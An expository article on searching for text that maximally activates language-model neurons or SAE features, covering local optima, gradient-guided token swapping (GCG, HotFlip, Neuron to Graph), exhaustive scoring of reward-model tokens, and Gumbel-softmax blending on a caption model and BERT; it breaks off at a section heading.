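# Local optima in the search for text that maximises a neuron's activation, and stochastic search methods

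## What it means to search for a neuron's strongest input

Activation maximisation is a method for studying a neural network by looking for the input that makes one part of it respond most strongly, in the hope that this input will reveal what the part does. The method comes from work on image models, where it is called "feature visualization" or "dreaming". An image is a grid of numbers, so a computer can work out which way to change each pixel to raise the response, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat. This does not work for text, because "York" can replace "car" but no text lies halfway between the two. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, attribute the method's long lack of success with language models to this discreteness.

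Most methods that search for text replace one word at a time and keep the replacements that raise the neuron's activation. Such a search can get stuck at a text that no single replacement improves, even though another text would activate the neuron far more strongly. A researcher who mistakes the text it found for the strongest input may draw the wrong conclusion about the network.

### Tokens, neurons and features

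A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically containing tens of thousands of tokens. Each token enters the model as a vector, called its embedding, and successive layers then update that vector using the tokens before it. A neuron is one unit in one of these layers, and it outputs one number, its activation, at each token.

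A text t of twelve tokens thus produces twelve activations for every neuron, and a search has to use one of them as the text's score, f(t). Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, use the activation at the last token. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, use the highest activation anywhere in the text.

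Neurons make awkward objects of study, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Much recent work looks at SAE features instead. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that takes the model's internal state at one token, a vector h, and tries to rebuild it from a short list of ingredients. Each ingredient is a fixed direction, and only a few may be active at once. One SAE that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained offered 131,072 directions for a state of 5,120 numbers and used about 64 of them per token. On text outside its training data it recovered about 70% of the variance in the state. Each direction is an SAE feature (some papers say "latent"), and its activation is

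a = max(0, v · h + b)

where v is the direction along which the SAE reads the feature and b is a fixed offset. Whenever v · h + b is negative, the activation is exactly zero. The same SAE also had a cut-off of about 1.6, below which the feature counted as off.

### Why search when a corpus is at hand

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running the model over a large body of real text, recording the neuron's activations, and reading the passages where they were highest, called the top dataset examples. This requires no optimisation, and a single pass over the text collects examples for thousands of neurons at once.

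A corpus may not contain the text that activates a neuron most strongly. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the corpora researchers scan are typically smaller than the model's training data, and a neuron's strongest trigger may be rare or never occur in ordinary text. Enlarging the corpus helps only slowly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 486 internal states from held-out documents and searched a corpus for the passage whose state had the highest cosine similarity to each, where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.50 with a corpus of 1.25 million tokens and 0.57 with 10 million, a gain of about 0.025 per doubling. At that rate, reaching 0.8 would take more than five billion tokens. The test concerned whole internal states rather than single neurons, so the exact figures do not carry over, but the search for a neuron's strongest input probably also improves slowly as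 the corpus grows.

Features of real text, such as topic and language, also often occur together. If a neuron's top examples are all French recipes, the neuron might respond to French, to cooking, or only to the combination, and a corpus without English recipes is not enough to tell which. Cardoso and colleagues make this point about topics and languages that occur together. A search that composes its own text can write a recipe without French, and one run of the model shows whether the neuron still fires. However, the search only maximises activation, so it will drop the French only if the text scores higher without it or if somebody forbids French words.

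A corpus scan takes about the same amount of computation however many neurons the researcher studies, whereas an optimisation must be run separately for each one. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds for one run on one graphics processor, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds on another. A single run for each of 131,072 features would occupy one processor for about 300 days at the slower speed and 120 days at the faster. The search takes much less computation than a scan for one neuron, or for a direction that nobody has yet scanned a corpus for, but it is far too slow for surveying a whole model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran optimisers of this kind on only 64 of their 486 targets when comparing methods, because the runs required so much computation.

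### How many texts there are

In symbols, the problem is to find

t* = argmax f(t), over all t in Vⁿ

where V is the vocabulary, n is the number of tokens in the text, and "argmax" means the text for which f is largest. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 12, the length that Thompson and colleagues used. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000^12 texts, or about 2.4 × 10^56. No computer will ever try them all.

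Exhaustive search is possible when the model and its input space are small. *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (He and Glass, 2018) tested a small character-level model with 33 symbols and inputs of at most six characters, running it on all 33^6 inputs, about 1.3 billion. None of them made the model output any of 18,000 random target strings. Because the search was exhaustive, this result shows that no such input exists, whereas any other kind of search might have missed one.

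Practical methods search texts close to the current one. The one-token neighbourhood of a text is the set of all texts that differ from it in exactly one token. With 12 positions and 49,999 alternatives for each, it has 599,988 members. About 1.65 × 10^11 texts differ in exactly two tokens, since there are 66 ways to choose two positions out of 12 and 49,999 × 49,999 ways to fill them.

Each run by Thompson and colleagues tested 256 texts in each of 300 rounds, for a total of 76,800 texts in 200 seconds. At that speed, trying every one-token neighbour of a single text would take about 26 minutes, and trying every two-token neighbour would take nearly 14 years.

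### Local and global optima

The global optimum is the text of the permitted length that activates the neuron most. A local optimum is a text that no single allowed change can improve, though a better text may exist.

An invented example makes the difference plain. Imagine a neuron in a model that reads only two-word texts. The first word is "red" or "New", the second is "car" or "York", and the activations are these:

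| Text | Activation | Texts one word away |
|---|---|---|
| red car | 4 | New car (2), red York (1) |
| New car | 2 | red car (4), New York (9) |
| red York | 1 | red car (4), New York (9) |
| New York | 9 | New car (2), red York (1) |

Greedy search, or hill climbing, moves to the best neighbour until no neighbour has a higher activation than the current text. From "red car", which has an activation of 4, it tries "New car" and gets 2, then "red York" and gets 1, so it stops. "Red car" is a local optimum. The global optimum is "New York", with an activation of 9, but the search never reaches it because that would mean changing both words at once.

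From "New car" or "red York", the same search goes straight to 9. Only one of the four starting points fails, so a restart, meaning a new search from another starting point, is an easy fix. It lowers the probability of failure from 1/4 with one random start to 1/16 with two independent ones. Restarts aren't guaranteed to work this well in a real search, because nobody knows what share of the 10^56 possible starting points leads to a good result.

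Whether a text is a local optimum also depends on which changes the search allows. If the search can change two words at once, "red car" is no longer one. With a real vocabulary, however, allowing two-word changes enlarges the neighbourhood to 1.65 × 10^11 texts.

The global optimum is nearly always unknown, so it is hard to tell how far short of it a search has stopped. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. A language model wrote 100 documents in reply to a prompt, and an optimiser then searched for a prompt that made those documents as likely as possible. This search maximised a probability instead of a neuron's activation, but it was the same kind of search, and the original prompt was a perfect answer by construction. Over 100 prompts, the optimiser's result never matched the model's behaviour as well as the original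 did. The starting point also mattered a great deal, and a search that began from a guess by GPT-4 beat one that began from arbitrary tokens on about 90 of the 100 prompts.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

That experiment used the optimiser Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Because the neighbourhood is so large, GCG guesses which replacements are promising and tests only some of those. According to the summary in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), it starts with arbitrary text and keeps the number of tokens fixed. GCG then repeats the following cycle.

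It begins by writing every token as a one-hot vector, a list of 50,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that are all 0 except for a 1 at that token's position. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding, just as looking it up would. Unlike a look-up, the multiplication has a derivative, so one can work out how f would change if the 0 for some other token rose slightly.

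A forward run and a backward run of the model give this slope for every token at every position, 12 × 50,000 slopes in all. Write g(i, b) for the slope that belongs to token b at position i. Replacing the present token a with b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in activation is

g(i, b) − g(i, a)

This first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the current text stays the same all the way to the new text. The second term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the first term alone determines their ranking.

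For each position, GCG shortlists the k tokens with the highest gradient estimates. Thompson and colleagues set k to 512, as did Cardoso and colleagues. With 12 positions, the shortlist has 6,144 replacements, about 1% of the neighbourhood. GCG draws a random sample from the shortlist (both groups used samples of 32), runs the model on each resulting text to measure its true activation, and moves to the text with the highest.

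In Melamed and colleagues' pseudocode for that last step, the best candidate replaces the current text even if it scores lower, so the score can fall from one round to the next. Including the current text in the comparison prevents this.

GCG builds on earlier methods. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the one-hot gradient as a way to find the single character whose replacement would most affect a text classifier. They argued that this saves computation, because one backward run replaces a separate forward run for every possible change. HotFlip picks the change using this gradient estimate. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient only to shortlist the top k tokens for one position at a time, then runs the model on each and keeps the best. He and Glass had done much the same two years earlier, with a shortlist of 100 tokens, sweeping through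 the positions until a full sweep brought no gain. GCG shortlists tokens for all positions at once and tests a random sample of them.

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG to create Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which works on a population of texts and adds a penalty for text that does not read fluently. With a population of one and no penalty, EPO reduces to GCG.

A GCG run can stop improving at a text that is not a local optimum, because each round tests only a random sample from a shortlist of replacements. Suppose that exactly one of the 6,144 shortlisted replacements would improve the current text, and that the text stays the same until the search finds it. A round of 32 draws has about a 0.5% chance of finding it, so the search needs about 133 rounds for an even chance. If the improving replacement is instead among the 594,000 neighbours that missed the shortlist, the search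 will never find it, because an unchanged text yields the same shortlist every time. Only trying all 600,000 neighbours can confirm that a text is a local optimum. In papers, "stuck in a local minimum" often means only that the search stopped improving (it is called a minimum because programs usually minimise the negative of the activation).

### Why a search stalls

A search can come to a halt for four different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

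Some words raise the activation only together, as "New" and "York" do in the table. Starting from "red car", changing "red" to "New" lowers the activation by 2, and changing "car" to "York" lowers it by 3. Adding these effects predicts 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 for "New York". The true value is 9, so the pair contributes 10 that neither word contributes alone. Even perfectly accurate scores for single words would not reveal this. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search to look for changes that work together. It carries several partly changed texts forward (ten in their experiments) instead of only the best one, and it did better than a greedy search. But the first change must still score well enough alone to be kept, and in a real vocabulary, a change that lowers the activation by 2 would have to rank among the ten best of several hundred thousand.

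On a plateau, the search has no signal. SAE features create plateaus because the formula turns every negative sum into zero. Where all the nearby texts score zero, the gradient is also zero and the shortlist is arbitrary. In the extreme case, a feature fires on a single token of the vocabulary, which gives the task what Cardoso and colleagues call a "needle-in-a-haystack" quality. About one in 4,200 random 12-token texts contains that token. If the feature fires wherever the token appears, 12 of the 600,000 neighbours of any other text would activate it, but nothing distinguishes them from the rest. It helps to maximise a quantity that does not flatten out. The sum v · h + b still varies when it is negative, and so does the cosine between v and h, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues use as their score. However, following the slope of either quantity is not guaranteed to lead to the right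 token.

A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck on words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. Suppose the best text contains "giraffe", which the vocabulary splits into "gir" and "affe". The search has to pass through a text with only one of these tokens, and it needs a spare position for the other. Thompson and colleagues identify this as a common trap when the search must also keep its text fluent, because the half-word makes the text much less fluent and may bring no rise in activation to compensate. The same mechanism keeps the search from reaching "New York", but here the cause is how the model splits text into tokens rather than what the neuron responds to. The remedy is therefore simpler, because the search can swap whole words or insert and delete tokens.

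Lastly, the gradient can be an inaccurate guide to which replacements help. It describes the effect of slightly raising one entry of a one-hot vector, whereas a replacement takes that entry from 0 to 1, and a neural network is far from linear over that range. Good replacements may then rank too low for the shortlist while useless ones fill it. Cardoso and colleagues found the estimate noisy in practice. Thompson and colleagues mention averaging the gradient over several neighbouring texts as a possible fix. A stall of this sort is not evidence about the neuron, because an improving replacement exists and the search failed to test it. More candidates or a longer shortlist may be enough to restart the search, but neither would help in the case of "red car".

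These stalls all look alike from the outside, and together they can cause many searches to fail. He and Glass used their sweeping search to look for inputs that would make a dialogue model produce replies it had already given to real messages, so an input for every reply was known to exist. Extra restarts and longer shortlists helped at first, but the success rate levelled off at around 60%. Their search kept the input at one fixed length, which may have put some of the original messages out of reach, but this seems unlikely to explain all of the missing 40%.

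### Three meanings of "representative"

When the search ends, the researcher would like to call the resulting text "representative" of the neuron, which can mean three quite different things.

It can mean that the text comes close to the global optimum. Nobody can check this directly outside toy settings, but the top dataset example offers a partial test. Cardoso and colleagues divide the activation of the text they found by the activation of that example. A ratio below 1 means that the search fell short, at least if the example fits within the permitted length. A ratio above 1 means that the search found text with a higher activation than any in the corpus, but it doesn't show how much higher the activation could go.

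It can also mean that other runs find similar text. This is easy to test by repeating the search from different starting points. Thompson and colleagues report that their search ended at very different points depending on the random seed. Agreement would have been more reassuring, but it would not have proved the text a good one, because runs that share a starting text, or a gradient with the same bias, can all get stuck at the same local optimum.

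It can also mean that the text is typical of what ordinarily activates the neuron. This is usually what the researcher wants to know, but the search does not maximise it. Thompson and colleagues themselves warn that the strongest inputs can mislead when they are unlike the neuron's usual ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features were worse at predicting where the features fire in real text when they were based on texts generated to activate the features strongly than when they were based on corpus passages.

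A text can be close to the global optimum and reproducible without being typical of what activates the neuron. Suppose the model containing the invented neuron only ever reads a car dealer's catalogue, with "red car" on every page and "New York" on none. "New York" is still the global optimum, and three out of four starting points still lead to it, but it is useless as a guide to what the neuron does in that catalogue. Restarts, larger edits and added randomness may bring a text nearer to the global optimum and make separate runs agree more often, but they would not solve this problem, because how typical the text is depends on the neuron and on what the model ordinarily reads.

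## Swapping single words in real sentences

A search can stay close to the text a neuron normally processes by starting from a real passage and changing only a little of it. Alex Foote (2022) did this in *Investigating Neuron Behaviour via Dataset Example Pruning and Local Search*, an entry for an interpretability hackathon. Foote took one of the dataset examples that most activated the neuron, cut it down to the few words that make the neuron fire, and then replaced those words one at a time with plausible alternatives. The aim was to learn which words the activation depends on, rather than to maximise it.

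### Cutting the example down

Top dataset examples can be long. Those in Foote's later work are 1,024 tokens each, of which perhaps five matter to the neuron. In the hackathon version, Foote extracts the core sentence and removes words step by step to find the shortest string that keeps a similar pattern and level of activation. Foote calls this string a Minimal Activating Example.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped judge the entries, liked the idea but pointed out a flaw. The model processes text from left to right, so the neuron's activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. Removing or replacing words after the neuron's peak can't change the peak, so it reveals nothing about the neuron.

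Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) then worked together on a fuller version called Neuron to Graph (*N2G*). It finds the token where the activation is highest, drops everything after it, and rebuilds the context backwards. It first runs the model on the peak token alone. If the activation is less than half of what it was in the full passage, N2G restores the preceding token and runs the model again, repeating this until the activation reaches half.

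They then measure how much each remaining token matters by masking it with a padding token:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked) / (activation before)

If masking a token lowers the activation from 4 to 1, its importance is 0.75, the threshold they used for keeping a token as necessary context.

The replacements come from BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. BERT supplies the most probable substitutes for each important token, and the researchers run the original model on each new text. A second paper, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), switches to a smaller, faster relative of BERT and keeps a new text if the activation at the peak token is at least half of what it was before the swap. These texts go into a graph that records which tokens activate the neuron and what has to come before them.

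### A neuron that fires on figure links

Foote's published example is neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an eight-layer model. The text that activates it looks like the tail end of a figure link in a scientific article. These are seven of the nine variants that Foote lists:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1)fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#;` | 2.90 |
| `(bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.04 |
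| `#bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.05 |
| `.](\\){#fig1` | 0.03 |
| `.](thumb){#fig1` | 0.02 |

In the last four rows, removing the `.]` from the front cuts the activation by almost 99%, from 2.90 to 0.04. Keeping the front but replacing the journal's code with "thumb" cuts it to 0.02. The neuron seems to activate strongly only when the text has both the opening of a link and a code of this kind, which would be hard to guess from a full page of scientific text.

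The first three rows illustrate Nanda's objection. The texts differ only after their shared opening, `.](bjc201`, and their activations agree to two decimal places. The neuron has probably peaked by the end of that opening, in which case the later changes could not have made any difference.

None of Foote's variants scores above 2.90. Foote tested only a few of the original text's several hundred thousand one-token neighbours, so these results don't show that the text is a local optimum.

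### A search that takes one step

Foote calls the second stage a "local search" but does not mention local optima or random search in the abstract. The search cannot get stuck at a local optimum in the usual sense, because every swap starts from the same pruned example, never from an already swapped text. Every text it finds is therefore at most one swap away from a string in the corpus.

For the invented neuron from the previous section, the top dataset example in the car dealer's catalogue is "red car", with an activation of 4. If BERT proposes both "New" and "York" as replacements, the method keeps "New car", whose activation of 2 is exactly half the original, and rejects "red York", whose activation is 1. A greedy search would have rejected both. The half-activation rule therefore keeps a text that is one swap away from "New York" and an activation of 9, but the method doesn't reach "New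 York" because it stops after adding "New car" to its graph.

Some real neurons have the same structure. Foote and colleagues found one that fires on almost any tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, as in "ab...ab". Any single swap in a repeated pair breaks the repetition, so reaching a different repeated pair takes two matching swaps at once.

Starting from several real passages partly makes up for this. Another neuron in the same study responds to a Dutch phrase, an English one ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish one. Single plausible swaps are unlikely to lead from the Dutch phrase to the Swedish one, but the researchers built each graph from ten passages, which covered all three phrases. The passages work like restarts, except that the neuron already fires on each one, so the search never begins on a plateau. But if the corpus had contained no Swedish, this method would not have found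 the Swedish phrase.

BERT narrows the search further. Suppose a pruned example has five important tokens and BERT gives ten substitutes for each. That makes 50 texts to test, out of about 250,000 that differ from the example by one token. The substitutes are words that could well occur in that position in real writing, so the method should do well on typicality. But it will miss any strange combination that activates the neuron strongly, because BERT would give it too low a probability for it to be tested.

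The method also deliberately accepts lower activations. Pruning can reduce the original activation by half, and a swap can halve it again, so a text in the finished graph can have as little as a quarter of the activation of the passage it came from. This is reasonable for describing a neuron, since its ordinary activations are mostly well below its maximum, but it would be unsuitable in a search for the maximum. Both Neuron to Graph papers still list better exploration of the input space as future work, and the second suggests "more sophisticated and extensive augmentation", meaning more and better replacements.

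### How well the graphs predict the neuron

A graph predicts where the neuron will fire, so it can be tested on text that wasn't used to build it. Foote and colleagues did this for every neuron in a six-layer model, building each graph from ten of the neuron's top 20 dataset examples and testing it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half of its maximum in the training data.

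They compared the graphs with two simpler methods. A token lookup predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that fired it before, whatever the context. An n-gram lookup also requires the preceding five tokens to match. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted firings that were real) and recall (the share of real firings that the method predicted). A perfect score is 1.

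| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| n-gram lookup | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both alternatives but describe neurons in the last layer poorly. Recall falls from 0.84 in the first layer to 0.68 in the last, and precision falls from 0.67 to 0.38, so false alarms are the larger problem. The researchers attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express and which depend on longer contexts. Stopping the pruning at half the activation may add to the false alarms, since it can remove context that the neuron needs to fire fully. The model was also a favourable test case because its design encourages each neuron to respond to a single thing, and the researchers expect more trouble with ordinary models.

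These scores are only partial evidence that the graphs are typical of the neuron. The test passages came from the same top 20 as the passages used to build the graphs, so the test measures how well a graph predicts the neuron's activation in its strongest passages. Foote and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that they left out weaker activations. The comparison is with lookup tables rather than an unrestricted search, so it doesn't show how much higher the activation could have gone.

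The method takes little compute. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor. That is a little over nine seconds per neuron, compared with 80 to 200 seconds for a single gradient-guided run in the studies described earlier. The 48 hours do not include scanning the corpus, which Nanda had already done and published.

### Scoring every one-token answer

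Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found the true optimum for single-token texts by brute force. They studied reward models, which read a question and an answer and output a score for how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. Here the score replaces the activation, but it is the final output of a whole network, not the output of a neuron inside one. It also varies between answers throughout its range, so a search for the best answer does not encounter the flat regions of zero activation found with an SAE feature.

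The researchers used ten open-source reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored highest, at about 4.6. Over the tokens that all ten models share, the mean score was −5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so "LOVE" was about seven standard deviations above the mean. "Felicity" scored nearly as high, as did "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In a second model from the same developer, "freedom" scored highest.

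We can also use this ranking to check how much a search loses by testing only plausible words. Christian and colleagues list the 20 most probable first tokens of an answer for several language models, including the one that the smallest reward model was built on. That model's list begins with "The", "A", "I" and "Well", and contains none of the reward model's 20 or so highest-scoring tokens, so a search that took its proposals from the list would have missed them all. The chat-trained version of the same language model does much better. Its list has "Love" first and "LOVE" fourteenth, so a search with 20 proposals would have found the global optimum, though it would have missed "felicity" and "sonder". Whether testing only plausible words lowers the maximum a search finds thus depends heavily on which model proposes them. Foote's method uses BERT, which fills blanks instead of answering questions,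 so the comparison is loose, but the same kind of loss seems likely there.

### Two tokens, three tokens and more

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are 6.6 × 10^10 possible two-token answers and 1.7 × 10^16 three-token ones. The researchers switched to GCG for these, using the smallest model. They report that the original GCG is prone to "self-loops" on texts of two to five tokens, where it keeps returning to texts it has already visited, and that they needed a modified version to avoid this.

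The best reported three-token answer is "** LIFE.", which scored 9.4. The asterisks are the usual code for bold type. An answer with "LOVE" and asterisks scored 9.0, about twice as much as "LOVE" alone. Neither the asterisks nor "LIFE" were among the highest-scoring single tokens in the exhaustive search, so combining those tokens would not have produced the best answer. Proposing plausible text might have, because the asterisks and "Life" were the chat-trained language model's second and third most probable openings.

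We don't know how close 9.4 is to the true maximum. An exhaustive search of two-token answers would have taken 256,000 times as many runs as the one-token search. Running GCG on one-token answers to see whether it found "LOVE" would have taken far less computation, but the researchers report no such comparison in their main text. The study therefore provides a known optimum only for one token and GCG results only for two or more, so the two can't be compared at the same length.

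The researchers also ran longer searches that didn't ask for a single word, which give some idea of how much the starting text matters. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", a search starting from a row of x's ended at 9.7, and one starting from a sensible reply about the question being subjective ended at 9.3. The second result still contained "best thing ever" and "subjective" from its starting text, surrounded by words such as "bespoke bliss". For the worst thing ever, the search from the sensible reply ended higher, at 7.7, compared with 7.5 from the x's. With so few runs, and starting texts that may differ in length, these gaps are too small to favour either start.

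When the researchers searched for the lowest score, they started one run from a list of the model's highest-scoring words, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "bliss". It ended at −16.3, close to the −17.0 reached from a row of x's, and both results were full of the same fragments of computer code. None of the starting text remained, so starting from a real sentence does not guarantee a realistic result. In Foote's method the text stays realistic because BERT proposes the words and the search stops after one swap.

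## Optimising blends of words: a small model and BERT

Instead of swapping whole words, a search can blend tokens at each position, such as 60% "red" and 40% "New", and adjust the proportions smoothly, as image methods adjust pixels. It then gradually forces each blend into a single token. This worked well on a small model in 2018 but was unreliable on BERT in 2020.

### From words to blends

The search can replace a one-hot vector with a vector that has 0.6 for "red" and 0.4 for "New". This gives a weighted average of the two words' embeddings, and the model can process this average even though no text corresponds to it. A blending method runs the model on these blends and needs real tokens only at the end, whereas GCG runs the model only on real texts.

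The invented neuron that prefers "New York" shows why this might help. Let p be the probability that the first word is "New" rather than "red", and q the probability that the second is "York" rather than "car". If we draw the two words independently, the average activation is

4(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + 9pq = 4 − 2p − 3q + 10pq

The slopes are −2 + 10q in the direction of "New" and −3 + 10p in the direction of "York". At p = q = 0.5 the slopes are 3 and 2, so gradient ascent raises both probabilities and ends at "New York", which a greedy search starting from "red car" never reaches. Maximising the average also gives the right answer in principle, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

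The local optimum is still there, though. At p = q = 0.1 the slopes are −1 and −2, so the search returns to "red car". Blending helps by letting the search start from a mixture that isn't close to any one phrase.

Averaging over 10^56 texts is infeasible, so the search gives the model a single blend and uses the neuron's activation on that blend instead. A neural network is not linear, so this activation may be far from the average over real texts, and the best blend may activate the neuron only weakly once it is converted to real text.

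### Noise and temperature

The usual way to deal with this is the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, devised for training networks that make random discrete choices internally. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, arrived at the same formula independently. At each position, the search stores a probability p_v for every token v and computes that token's weight in the blend:

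y_v = exp((log p_v + g_v) / τ) / Σ_w exp((log p_w + g_w) / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the weights add up to 1. The noise term is g_v = −log(−log u_v), where u_v is a new random number between 0 and 1 that the search draws for each token at every step. The temperature is τ.

The noise has this formula because it makes the token with the largest weight an exact random draw from the probabilities p_v. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the second has the larger weight in 30% of draws, and Maddison and colleagues prove that this holds at every temperature. The search therefore still gets gradients from blends dominated by the less likely token. But a token whose probability has fallen to one in 100,000 dominates the blend only about once in 100,000 steps.

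The temperature sets how evenly the blend is spread. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become weights of about 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 10, stay the same at τ = 1, and become 0.9998 and 0.0002 at τ = 0.1. A blend at low temperature is almost a real token, so its activation is close to that of a real text. But the gradient becomes erratic, because a small change in the probabilities usually barely changes the blend and occasionally switches it to another token. At high temperature the gradient is steady, but it is computed on inputs unlike any text. Jang and colleagues start high and lower the temperature to a small value above zero, stopping at 0.5 in one of their experiments.

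Simulated annealing also lowers a temperature, but its temperature controls how readily the search accepts a worse text. The Gumbel-softmax has no acceptance step.

### Five methods on a small model

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. Its two halves share one embedding table. One is a language model that predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes.

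The researchers looked for the five-word string that most activated each neuron, and compared five methods:

- Corpus search takes the best string from a large body of similar text.
- Embedding optimisation adjusts the five embeddings freely, then replaces each with the nearest real word's.
- Word optimisation adjusts the weights of all the words in the vocabulary, without limits, then picks the word with the largest weight at each position.
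- Softmax optimisation does the same but keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.
- Gumbel-softmax optimisation adds the noise and the falling temperature.

Only the last of these beat corpus search. The freely adjusted embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, so replacing them with words changed the input drastically. Unlimited weights could grow very large or negative, which never happens with real text. The softmax prevents that, but its best blend may still be spread over many words, none of which works well alone.

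Poerner and colleagues tested 160 randomly chosen neurons in the projection layer, the final layer of each half. In the language model, a projection neuron's activation is the score for how likely one particular word, such as "umbrella", is to come next. In the hidden layers, they also tested groups of neurons, because a single hidden neuron's output levels off and is too easy to maximise.

A paired t-test on the activations gave t-values of −23.5 for the visual projection layer and −33.6 for the language model's. For the hidden layers, they were −14.1 and −21.7 respectively. The minus signs mean that corpus search produced lower activations than the Gumbel-softmax. A t-value measures how clearly a difference stands out from the variation between neurons, so it doesn't directly give the size of the gain. With 160 neurons, the projection-layer values imply that the average gain was about 1.9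 and 2.7 times the standard deviation of the gains, so the Gumbel-softmax must have produced higher activations on nearly every neuron in those layers.

The seven examples that Poerner and colleagues print show gains of between 16% and 43%. These are four of them, with misspellings that come from the model's own dictionary:

| Neuron | Corpus search | Activation | Gumbel-softmax | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
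| "race" (language) | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| "umbrella" (language) | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| "windshield" (language) | the view through a car | 10.42 | logging jeep watch through cracked | 14.87 |
| 315th neuron (visual) | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |

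The most interesting case is the "race" neuron, for which corpus search suggested horse racing but the optimised string contains words for both horses and motorbikes. Captions rarely mention the two together, so a single top caption was unlikely to show both. A longer list of top captions might have shown both. Confirming that the motorbike words raise the activation would still require testing them alone.

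The optimised strings also differed between the two halves of the model. Those for the visual half rarely contained function words such as "a" and "and", which were common in the corpus strings because they are common in captions. The visual half seems to ignore such words, which corpus search alone would not have revealed. Strings optimised for the language half sometimes kept the function words just before the predicted word, as in "under an".

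None of these strings reads like a caption, but most suggest the same subject as the corpus string. We don't know how close they come to the global optimum. The study also includes no search that swaps real words, although HotFlip, the gradient-guided swapping method, was already a year old. So we can't tell whether blending escapes local optima that swapping would have hit.

### Why the method was unreliable on BERT

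Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the method to BERT. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, and did not let the search change the special markers that BERT needs at the beginning and end of its input. When they did, the search failed completely.

In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, a gain of 31%, but the sentence turned to gibberish. Results were unpredictable. The search did worse when it could change whole sentences than when it could change only a single word, and it did not consistently recover even its starting activation. While the temperature is high, the starting sentence becomes a blend of words, and the search is not guaranteed to find the original again. A search that swaps words and keeps its best text can never end below its starting activation.

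To see what was going wrong, Bäuerle and Wexler allowed only one word to change. They could then run BERT on every word in the vocabulary at that position and find the true optimum.

In one case the best word was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, the search kept discarding tokens until it could choose only between the word endings "-pile", "-gas" and "-gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. Early in the search, the gradient measures what a token adds to a blend of many others, which may be a poor predictor of the token's effect alone. By the time the blend was close to a single token, the search had already ruled out "hands".

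The noise is supposed to give such tokens another chance. But Bäuerle and Wexler's printed formula only divides the token scores by the temperature and applies the softmax, with no noise term. They may have simplified it. If their code also left out the noise, the search had no random draws to bring "hands" back, and the experiment tested only the effect of falling temperature. Even with the noise, "hands" would rarely have reached the top with a very low weight.

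The other case involved a neuron that responded strongly to "for". Tokens with similar embeddings barely activated it, and none of those the researchers displayed was among its thirty most activating words. The activation is a narrow spike around one token, so the slope elsewhere provides little information about where the spike is. Lowering the temperature more slowly, which might save "hands", would not widen this spike.

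A reconstruction test by Bäuerle and Wexler is evidence that a programming error in the gradient did not cause the poor results. They ran BERT on a sentence, saved the activations of an entire layer, and used the same optimisation method to recover the sentence, starting from a random one of the same length. This worked fairly well, especially for the early layers. In later layers the search replaced some words with related ones, such as "venues" for "sites". They concluded that the approach had "no major conceptual flaws". Code with a broken gradient is unlikely to have recovered the sentences, so the schedule and the shape of the landscape are the more likely causes of the failures.

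### Why reconstruction is easier

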